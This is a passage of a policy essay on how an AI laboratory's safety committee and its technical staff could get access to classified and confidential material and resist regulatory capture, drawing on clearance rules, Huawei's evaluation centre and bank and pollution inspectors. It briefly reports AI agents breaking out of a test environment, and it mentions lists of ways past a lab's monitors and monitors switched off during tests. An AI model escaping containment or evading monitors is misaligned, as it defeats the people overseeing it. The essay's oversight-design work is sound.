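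The nonprofit could try to get its own clearance. Under eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, no organisation can apply for itself, but a cleared contractor can sponsor another organisation, so the corporation could in principle sponsor its controlling nonprofit. But sponsorship is meant for organisations that need classified information to take part in a contract, and it is unclear whether overseeing the contractor would count. The government can also decide that a contractor's parent organisation needs clearance, which is probably more likely to work.

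It would also be slow. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, gives the average waits for contractors' staff in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year:

| Stage | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| **Total** | **197** | **243** |

These figures look worse than older ones partly because officials now average all cases, whereas they used to leave out the slowest tenth. By the older method, the government-wide waits in *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026) were 92 days for Secret and 205 for Top Secret. But the change of method does not explain the whole difference, since GAO found that initial Top Secret cases took longer and longer between 2022 and 2025. An engineer who waited 243 days for clearance could miss two major releases.

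Officials can grant temporary access sooner if they find nothing adverse, and they usually accept a clearance that someone already holds. This helps a board hire American citizens, especially former officials, but not the many AI researchers who are citizens of other countries, because the government clears foreigners only in rare cases and never for Top Secret or intelligence information.

### Directors without clearance

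Directors may also lack clearance. Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the government can require them to obtain it or let the company formally exclude them from classified information. To exclude a director, the company's board resolves that the director "will not require, will not have, and can be effectively and formally excluded from" the information. The resolution must also state that the director's position does not enable them to harm the company's performance of classified contracts.

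That last statement would be awkward for the SSC, whose members can halt a model. An official who thought a halt might disrupt a defence contract could insist that the members get security clearances, which would help them oversee the work. Or the official could press OpenAI to keep the contract outside the committee's authority.

A company can exclude an organisation, as well as a person, from access to classified information. The equivalent rule for nuclear work, the NRC's *§ 95.18 Key personnel*, lists trustees among the people a company can exclude. Anthropic's trustees might be easier to exclude than the SSC because they don't approve models, although they elect most of the directors.

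A laboratory might adapt a model for an intelligence agency, and during a secret test its AI agents might break out of their environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The cleared engineers would know, but if the test itself is classified, nobody may tell the directors excluded from classified information that it took place. The next month, those directors could approve a public model built on the same foundations.

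Even then, a technical staff could still see most of what it needs. The original training run, the ordinary tests and the company's monitors are not usually classified, and the faults behind the attack on Hugging Face were all in unclassified work of this kind. Secrecy matters more if insiders are misusing the technology, because a project that most of the board is not allowed to discuss would be excellent cover for executives who wanted to keep a powerful model to themselves.

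### Cleared board committees

Some American defence contractors already have directors whose job is to oversee secret work. They are mostly companies with foreign owners. When a foreign investor could influence a company that holds secrets, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes the company accept limits on that influence. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* sets out several versions. If the foreign owner controls the company but keeps seats on its board, the usual agreement requires:

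- three outside directors, who are cleared American citizens with no earlier ties to the company or its owner
- one or two cleared executives on the board
- one or two directors who represent the owner and have no clearance.

The outside directors and cleared executives form a permanent Government Security Committee. A facility security officer and a technology control officer advise the committee, and the technology control officer helps keep restricted technology away from the foreign owner. Management selects the security officer, but the committee's chair must approve the appointment and any replacement. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* requires outside directors to make sure DCSA is told of any known attempt to break the agreement.

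Verstein (2018), in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, counted about 400 companies with such arrangements, including the American operations of Rolls-Royce, BAE and Siemens. He had to work out how the system operates from interviews, archives and information requests, because the government will not publish a list of the companies or their directors. He judged the security results mixed. Many of the directors are former spies and military officers, and he thought the system encouraged a cosy relationship between the government and its contractors. He still suggested that it might be worth extending to domestic defence contractors, which would include the AI laboratories.

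The arrangement shows that some of a board's members and advisers can see secret work while their colleagues do not. But these committees exist to protect secrets and keep classified contracts running, and their members are not required to ask whether the product is dangerous. A laboratory's committee would need advice from an engineer as well as a security officer, and the engineer should have the same protection against being replaced by management.

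### Huawei's evaluation centre

Britain found a way to give inspectors access to both government and company secrets. British telephone companies had bought a lot of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and the government worried that China might use it to spy on calls or shut down networks. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, where British staff looked for weaknesses in its products. The staff had high-level British security clearance, so the intelligence agencies could share classified information with them. Huawei was willing to let them read its source code because they were its own employees.

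In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised the arrangement because it thought a company policing itself was unlikely to provide enough assurance, or to appear to. It wanted the staff to work for GCHQ. The government's national security adviser reviewed the centre that year and rejected the idea, largely because he expected Huawei's own employees to get better access to its code and engineers. Instead, GCHQ would have a leading role in choosing the centre's senior staff, and a new board would oversee the centre. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy and members from government departments and telephone companies. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters.

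In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board advised that the centre had done enough to deal with the risks to national security. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, the board concluded that the centre had done all the technical work the government required, but that the board could give "only limited assurance" about the risks. One difficulty was that Huawei's methods of building software did not let the centre confirm that the code it had read was the code running in British networks. A laboratory's overseers have the same problem if they can't tell whether the model the company tested is the one it will release.

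The next report found further serious faults in Huawei's engineering but did not blame them on the Chinese state, according to Li and Soo in the *South China Morning Post*. The sixth report came in 2020. According to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*, government experts thought the centre's technical ability had improved, and Ernst & Young had no major concern about its independence. The board could still give only limited assurance.

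People on Huawei's payroll reported faults that hurt Huawei, year after year, which is good evidence against the view that whoever pays an inspector decides what the inspector finds. But Huawei was under pressure that few companies face. It did not choose or judge the inspectors' work alone, and a hostile intelligence service was, in a sense, watching it.

The centre was much less successful at getting the faults fixed. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2020 Annual Report* notes that the board had no direct say in Huawei's wider strategy, and the faults came from the way Huawei wrote software everywhere. When Britain announced in July 2020 that it would remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027, the immediate reason was that American sanctions had cut the company off from the chips it relied on. An SSC with a similar centre would have more power to get faults fixed,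 since it can refuse to approve a model until OpenAI repairs them.

### The 1988 study of missile defence

Staff with clearance may still be unable to publish what they find. In late 1985 Congress told the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study whether President Reagan's missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative, could work and survive a Soviet attack. Congress asked for a classified report and a public one.

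The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) delivered the classified report at the end of August 1987. It then had to agree with the Defense Department on what it could publish. In the preface to *SDI* (1988), OTA complained that the wheels of bureaucracy had turned "very slowly—when they turned at all". The talks only began to progress in late November, when the Pentagon office that ran the missile-defence programme intervened. Its staff helped OTA revise the whole text until both considered it unclassified. The department agreed to the publication of nine chapters but refused the last three, which covered how an enemy might defeat the system.

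OTA argued that those chapters were general and contained nothing an adversary did not already know, and that withholding them therefore only stifled debate in the United States. It printed their tables of contents and summarised their main conclusions in the first chapter. The report appeared in May 1988, about nine months after Congress received the secret version. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported the two most damaging findings, that Soviet missiles might knock out an early version of the system and that its software might fail the first time anyone used it.

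Classification did not stop the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) from advising Congress, because members had the full report. It mostly hurt outsiders, who could read the conclusions about how the system might fail but not the analysis behind them. The office whose programme OTA was criticising was more helpful than other parts of the department, so self-interest alone does not explain the obstruction. On a laboratory's board, secrecy would separate cleared members from uncleared ones. A cleared member could tell the others that she had read the staff's secret memo and would vote against the project, but she could not explain her reasons.

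The opposite complaint was that OTA was careless with secrets. In *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, the Heritage Foundation paper that accused OTA's missile-defence staff of bias, Warner (1984) said the office might have compromised national security. An overseer's staff will face the same charge whenever their findings are unwelcome, and they can answer it better if they have kept careful records of who saw what.

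### Protecting trade secrets

Companies have less power over their trade secrets than governments have over classified information, because courts and regulators can order a company to hand its secrets over. Courts also have plenty of practice at limiting the harm from disclosure. When two technology firms sue each other, each side's experts may have to read the other's source code. The federal court for northern California publishes a model order for such cases, which combines a duty of confidentiality, a locked room with a computer that has no internet connection, and an optional two-year ban on certain work for rivals.

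A duty of confidentiality costs least and interferes least with the work. Federal officials who disclose trade secrets without authority can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year. A board's staff would instead sign a contract, and the company could sue them for breaking it. But a contract punishes a leak only after it has happened, and a loosely worded one can silence people who should speak. A 2016 federal law protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It may not protect an engineer who reports something dangerous but legal, such as a company switching off its monitors during a test. The contract should therefore name the people the staff can always talk to, including every member of the committee and, for OpenAI, the California Attorney General. OpenAI's dispute with the three safety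 employees it dismissed in October suggests how much trouble unclear rules can cause.

Supervised reading rooms protect the most sensitive material better, because nobody can take the files away. They work well for a few thousand lines of code but less well for AI transcripts, since one test can produce hundreds of hours of activity and the staff would need their own software in the room to search it. If the company runs the room, it can also see which files the staff open, and executives could work out what the staff suspect before the staff have written anything. The committee should therefore run the room itself, with the company's security team checking only that nothing leaves.

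A ban on working for rivals is meant to protect secrets that people remember. It would be much less of a burden on a board's permanent staff than on outside evaluators, because the staff work for only one overseer anyway. After staff leave, however, a California court would probably not enforce the ban. A narrower promise, such as not advising a rival for a year on a training method they had studied, would be fairer to them, but the court might not enforce that either.

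### Leaks and lockouts

The best argument for limiting access is that stolen model weights cannot be taken back. But the technical staff seldom need the weights themselves, since they can run a model on the company's computers without being able to copy it. At a company with thousands of employees, giving ten more people access adds little risk, at least if they work on the company's systems. Their files may pose a greater risk, because a staff that did its job well would keep a list of every known way past the laboratory's monitors, and a thief might prefer that list to most of what ordinary employees know. The staff should therefore store their findings separately from one another and delete the details of a fault once the company has fixed it.

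It is harder to notice when a company denies technical staff the files they need. A company that withholds one file in ten can always cite security, and the staff cannot judge that reason without seeing the file. OpenAI's terms with Apollo have this weakness. A board could require a named executive to explain each refusal in writing within two days, and let an independent referee read the disputed file. It could also decline to vote until the referee had ruled. Executives would then find it easier to hand over most files than to argue about them.

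No referee chosen by the board could overrule the government's decision to deny or revoke a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal appeals board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying a worker clearance, and courts have mostly stayed out of such decisions since. This allows presidents to revoke the clearances of their critics. In April 2025 Donald Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. He also ordered clearances suspended at the security company where Krebs worked. A technical staff that had advised against a model the Pentagon wanted could lose its access in the same way.

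The board's best chance to prevent this is before the laboratory signs a secret contract, when the board can refuse consent unless the agency agrees to clear at least two directors and two of their engineers. An agency that badly wants the model has a reason to agree. OpenAI's SSC could insist on this now if its approval right covers such work. Once the contract is running, the excluded directors may not know enough about the project to object to it.

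## Will the staff come to share the laboratory's view?

An engineer with a good salary, a security clearance and full access to a laboratory's logs may still stop asking awkward questions. After two years there, she knows which managers are honest, and she remembers that the last three delays she recommended found no problems. When she hears that a monitor was off for a day, she assumes there was a good reason. She is often right, so neither she nor the board that employs her can easily tell whether she has learned from experience or lost her independence.

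Regulatory capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. A board's engineers may go easy on a company because they hope to work there, depend on it for information, or like and admire the people they are checking. These motives are more likely than bribery, since few AI researchers would take a bribe.

### How capture happens

Older theories of capture assume that regulators act in their own interest. A regulator who wants to work in the industry one day has a reason not to annoy it, even if no company ever mentions a job. Few companies train frontier models, so an engineer leaving the staff of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) might have only six likely employers, including OpenAI. By the reported average, the shares an OpenAI employee receives in a year are worth more than seven years' pay at the top of the general US federal scale.

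An overseer can also adopt a company's view because it has no other source of facts. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had resident inspectors there throughout, as it does at every operating American nuclear plant, yet a few months earlier it had let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection. In 2006 the owner admitted that employees had misled the NRC and agreed to pay $28 million.

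A company can get a similar result by sending too much information. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) cites research on how interest groups inundate American agencies with complex material that the agencies have to consider. A laboratory could send ten engineers more transcripts than they could read without breaking any promise about access.

Kwak, a law professor, is mainly interested in what he calls cultural capture, which works through shared assumptions about the world. He argues that regulators are more willing to accept a position from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially.

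Much of his evidence comes from experiments in other settings. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted other trainees, although the army had formed the platoons at random. In another experiment, players in a bargaining game offered more money to people who had supposedly done well in a trivia quiz, though the researchers had in effect chosen those people at random. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on how fast the colleagues behind them worked, but only if they often shared shifts with those colleagues.

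None of this proves that a regulator ever changed a decision for such reasons. But Kwak recounts an anecdote from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial company. An executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man, who worked for the company's bank regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, admits that he cannot isolate the effect of cultural capture, because every regulatory decision has several possible causes and nobody measures social ties between regulators and lobbyists, such as how many of their children go to school together. For example, officials who loosened bank rules before 2008 may have done so because they believed economists who told them that free markets would make credit cheaper.

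### A small research community

Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest where regulators resemble people in the industry and know many of them, where the industry has high status and an attractive purpose, and where the issues are technical and the right answer is unclear. Frontier AI seems to fit this description as well as any industry. People who test models and people who build them often studied in the same departments and cite each other's papers. METR has disclosed that some of them are close friends or partners.

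Many safety researchers joined laboratories because they were worried about AI. An engineer working for the SSC would deal every day with people who share her fears and have thought about them for longer. Some of them also believe that a careful company has to stay ahead of careless ones. If she comes to agree with them, she will see each delay as a danger to the public as well as a cost to OpenAI, and she will want better evidence before recommending one.

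If AI companies cannot offer a board's staff shares or jobs, they may rely more on cultural influence. Kwak reasons that an industry will do this as bribes and similar inducements become harder to use. A company can still invite the staff to its research seminars, and they should probably go, because that is where they would learn how the next model works.

### The New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks, and by 2008 some of its examiners had offices inside them. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why supervision had failed before the financial crisis. Beim could ask anyone anything and expected his report to stay internal, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

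His 27 pages described groupthink. Managers looked for consensus and passed findings through so many layers of review that little remained of them, according to a ProPublica investigation that Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014) reprinted. Examiners were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting their superiors. Several people told Beim that supervisors had shown the banks "excessive deference", and one said he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Officials asked Beim to take the phrase "regulatory capture" out of the report, as ICBA's *Regulatory Capture Old News for Community Banks* (2014) recounts. (ICBA represents small banks, which compete with the ones the New York Fed was accused of favouring.)

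Examiners blamed their managers as much as the banks. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) quotes examiners describing how demoralising it was when a bank complained about them and senior officials did not back them up. Some said the deference to banks came from a lack of seniority and training. The interviews come from one institution after a disaster, when everyone had a reason to blame somebody else, but people spoke in confidence and their accounts are consistent.

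Beim had also advised the New York Fed in 1997, when he told it to spend more time understanding the banks' businesses and to monitor them continuously, without waiting for a year-end examination. His advice was probably right, and people now give much the same advice about AI laboratories. But examiners who follow it spend far more time with the people they examine.

Carmen Segarra, who joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. She had concluded that Goldman lacked a proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and her superiors pressed her to soften that conclusion. In another recording, her manager called one of Goldman's deals "legal but shady". After a meeting with the bank about the deal, a colleague suggested telling Goldman that their questions were not criticism, because he worried it might stop volunteering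 information. His concern was reasonable, and it shows how depending on a company for facts can make an examiner reluctant to seem critical.

The New York Fed dismissed Segarra after seven months. When ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published the recordings in September 2014, the Fed categorically rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed her for her performance, not for raising concerns. Goldman said it did have a policy on conflicts. A judge had already thrown out Segarra's lawsuit because the whistleblower law she relied on did not cover her claims, so no court decided whether the examiners had been too soft.

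The recordings come from one side of an employment dispute and mostly concern one team. That November ProPublica published a second report, about turmoil in the team that monitored JPMorgan, and Hockett (2014) cited it in Senate testimony. At the same hearing Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Dudley whether a supervisor should act like a police officer on the beat. He compared the job to a fire warden's instead. Kwak would expect the choice of comparison to matter, because people tend to behave as they think someone in their role should.

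### Examiners who take turns

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) tests whether a different examiner would have been stricter with the same bank, which interviews cannot show. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns examining many state-chartered American banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for small banks. Because the turns follow the calendar, both groups should, on average, see banks in similar condition.

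Each bank examination ends in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who tended to upgrade them again at the next visit. The gap was widest in ratings of a bank's management, which depend most on the examiner's judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital while federal examiners were in charge.

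In states whose examiners were most lenient compared with federal ones, more banks failed, and fewer repaid the money the government lent them during the financial crisis.

In 2013, Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption, including the hope of a job in banking, as an explanation for state examiners' leniency. In a 2012 version of the study, they had thought capture by the industry might explain some of the differences between states. The examiners were gentler where local unemployment was high, which suggests that they worried jobs would be lost if a bank stopped lending. They also had less money and fewer skilled people.

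An AI laboratory's overseers have similar worries. California collects a lot of tax from AI companies, officials in Washington want American laboratories to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and OpenAI's nonprofit owns a large part of the company. A staff that shares these concerns may be lenient even if the laboratory has never tried to influence it. As a modest remedy, the study also suggests giving examiners enough people and money to do the job.

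### Whether later jobs make regulators lenient

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) loses many of its lawyers to firms that defend companies against it. A lawyer who wants such a job might go easy on those firms, or try to impress them by winning. Ed deHaan and three other accounting researchers studied which happens in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About a third had left for private law firms, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*.

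SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the agency had tended to be more aggressive while they worked there. They referred more cases to the Justice Department or more often named a chief executive as a defendant, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), which described an early version of a study of these lawyers. The researchers concluded that lawyers advanced their careers mostly by showing skill, though they found some signs that some curried favour.

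The result depends on how well researchers can measure a lawyer's hope of a job offer. *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"* (Hayes, 2015) examines how the researchers measured both the lawyers' incentives and the strictness of enforcement. The job a lawyer later took is only a rough guide to the job she wanted, and firms may not have hired the lenient lawyers who were hoping for an offer.

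Banks that hire former regulators may benefit in ways the public would welcome. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster, in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), found that financial firms took less risk after hiring a former regulator to a senior post. They saw this as a sign that firms wanted the regulators' knowledge, and found little evidence that regulators had done the firms favours before being hired. But a firm that had already decided to be more careful might hire a former regulator to help, so the hire may not have caused the drop in risk.

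Other evidence is less comforting. When the SEC finds something unclear in a company's accounts, it sends a letter, and the company may have to amend the accounts. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a study in which companies that used former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending than companies that used other lawyers. Their shares also did 3.9 percentage points better afterwards. Lawyers who had left the SEC recently accounted for the effect, and the researchers attribute this to their familiarity with former colleagues. The advantage may also come from recent leavers knowing best what the SEC currently accepts.

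*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research on SEC staff inconclusive, which still seems fair. That research also concerns lawyers, and a law firm that defends companies has an obvious reason to hire someone who used to beat it. A laboratory has an equally obvious reason to hire an engineer who can break its safeguards. It may be less willing to hire one who delayed a profitable model for four months because the evidence was thin, though that delay could be more valuable to the board than her work breaking safeguards.

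These studies mostly test whether staff trade leniency for jobs, so they would miss a shared outlook. In an analysis in ProMarket, none of the SEC enforcement lawyers the author identified from 2015 left to bring ordinary lawsuits on behalf of shareholders. None of the enforcement division's managers in January 2020 had ever worked for the firms that bring those suits. The author suggests cultural capture as a reason, but pay and prestige could explain this pattern just as well.

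### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to keep inspectors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 many of the more polluting ones have had to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the state's pollution control board. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But the plant chose the auditor and paid for the audit. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

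Working with the state's board, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 of these plants, chosen at random, had audits under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
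3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants that were still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty in both groups.

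| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of soot and dust that fell just within the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as legal | about 29% | about 5% |

"Just within" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported nearly three-quarters of their soot and dust readings in this range, presumably because a plant that narrowly passes attracts little attention. The auditors reported that 7% of soot and dust readings were above the limit, while the engineers found 59%.

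Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. Better firms joining the scheme therefore cannot explain the improvement. The new rules removed most false reporting, but not all of it.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This matches how the board punished plants. When its inspectors found a plant more than ten times over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over the limit.

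Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they cannot tell which ones made the auditors' reports more accurate. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had no comparison group for the bonus alone. They doubt that higher pay without checks would have changed much, since auditors could have kept the money and continued to invent readings.

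The experiment supports having someone other than the AI company choose and pay the inspectors. It is less useful for preventing cultural capture, because Gujarat's auditors knew the truth, or knew that they had not looked for it, and reported something else. An engineer who sincerely trusts a laboratory isn't hiding anything, though she might look harder if she expected a backcheck.

Pollution is also much easier to measure. Two competent teams using the same method at the same pipe should get similar numbers, but two teams testing a model can disagree because one gave it more time or better tools. A third team may not settle which was right. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and could assign dozens of audit firms to them at random, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers. Gujarat's board regularly punished bad polluters, cutting off the utilities of about one plant in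 ten in the year before the study. Honest reports would probably change less if they went to an overseer that never stopped a release.

### Remedies and what they cost

Regulators have traditionally rotated inspectors to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect. The NRC normally limits a resident inspector to seven years at one plant. A limit that long would not yet have moved anyone who had been checking OpenAI since it released ChatGPT four years ago. A three-year limit would replace about a third of a ten-person staff each year, just as they had learned to read the company's logs. The NRC can also send an experienced inspector to another of its more than 50 sites, while the SSC oversees only one company. The SSC would do better to rotate its engineers between subjects, for example by moving someone from cybersecurity to training runs after two years. That engineer would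 work with new people and keep most of what she knows. Gujarat's three-year limit suggests that rotation alone would not do much, because auditors there still needed the next plant's business.

Cooling-off periods restrict what staff can do after they leave. Former senior SEC officials cannot appear before the agency for a client for a year after leaving, but they can still advise one behind the scenes, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out. Congress passed a stricter rule for senior bank examiners in 2004, after the examiner in charge of Riggs Bank went to work there. For a year after leaving, they may not take any pay from a bank they recently examined. A board would want a rule closer to the one for bank examiners. The study of SEC letters suggests that even a short wait helps, since people who had left recently had the greatest effect.

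Some good people will refuse a job with such a rule. If a third of the ten-person staff left each year, paying each person who left for six months would cost about $700,000 a year, not counting the cash paid in place of shares. A two-year wait would be safer, but an engineer who spent two years outside the field would return with badly outdated skills.

A ban on owning shares in AI laboratories would exclude few experts other than those who cannot sell their shares. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies similar rules on shares in nuclear companies to many of its employees. A ban removes the most embarrassing conflict of interest, but it does not cover the shares an engineer hopes to receive in her next job, and a cooling-off period only delays those.

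Rival teams would be the most expensive option. The SSC could copy Gujarat and pay an outside evaluator to repeat one in five of its staff's tests, chosen at random, on the same version of the model. Fear of embarrassment would keep the staff alert, and the committee could treat a growing gap between the two sets of results as a warning that something had changed. But this needs a second group of specialists when there are hardly enough for the first, and they would probably come from the same community. Both teams should also examine the same release. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision of American banks became more lenient when their two examiners began taking turns instead of both examining them every period. If the teams alternated, a laboratory could hold back its problematic models until the more lenient team's turn.

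A cheaper version is to require two people to approve every finding, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest for outside assessors, or to appoint one member of staff as an official devil's advocate, an idea Kwak likes. But colleagues soon learn to discount someone who objects because her role requires it, so the board should at least let her choose which reviews to challenge.

A regulator can let staff dissent in writing and lose almost none of its expertise. An NRC employee who disagrees with a decision can file a "differing professional opinion", which goes to a panel of people who were not involved. The employee can propose names for one of the seats and can appeal the result. The Federal Reserve took a similar step in November 2014, when its board in Washington announced a review of whether senior officials were hearing about disagreements among examiners at the largest banks.

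Beim's report suggests that a laboratory's directors should get each engineer's view before the staff agree on a common text, since the search for agreement weakened findings in New York. Executives will naturally quote the engineer with the mildest view. The procedure also can't help once all the staff think alike, but the record would at least show that they do. If the staff wrote nine dissents in their first year and none in their third, the committee should ask why.

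Kwak also recommends recruiting regulators from different backgrounds. A hospital auditor or a bank security engineer will not have gone to graduate school with anyone at OpenAI, and may be less impressed by its researchers. Both would still rely on the frontier specialists to understand the models.

### A staff with its own agenda

A staff that is independent of the laboratory can still be unfair to it. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose employees often join because they care about the environment. Some critics say environmental groups have captured the agency. If a board's engineers all joined its staff because they feared a catastrophe, they might report every result accurately and still recommend a delay each time, because no test could satisfy them.

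Ambition can also make staff too quick to object to a model. If the SEC's lawyers advanced their careers by being aggressive, an evaluator might advance hers by finding something alarming. She would get public credit for stopping a model but not for correctly passing one. Needless delays can do harm too, since a new model may have better safeguards than the one people keep using in the meantime.

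A board could ask staff to write down, before each release, how likely they think particular failures are, and then compare those estimates with what happens. Staff who predict ten disasters and see none should lose some credibility, and so should staff who miss one. The comparison works badly for models whose release the staff block, because the company will usually fix the suspected fault and nobody will learn whether it was real. The SSC could partly make up for this by having an outside evaluator rerun the original tests on a few of the blocked models.

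The staff could also become too loyal to the person who hired them. Engineers who relied on Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, for their budget would soon learn which findings he liked, and might be slow to tell him that a model he had approved was unsafe. The Office of Technology Assessment nearly lost its credibility in 1977 over complaints that one senator was running it.

The obvious protection is to divide the chair's power over the staff among all the committee's members. The committee could appoint the head of staff for a fixed term and vote on any dismissal, and every member could receive each memo at the same time. A chair who disagreed with a memo would then have to answer it in front of colleagues who had already read it.
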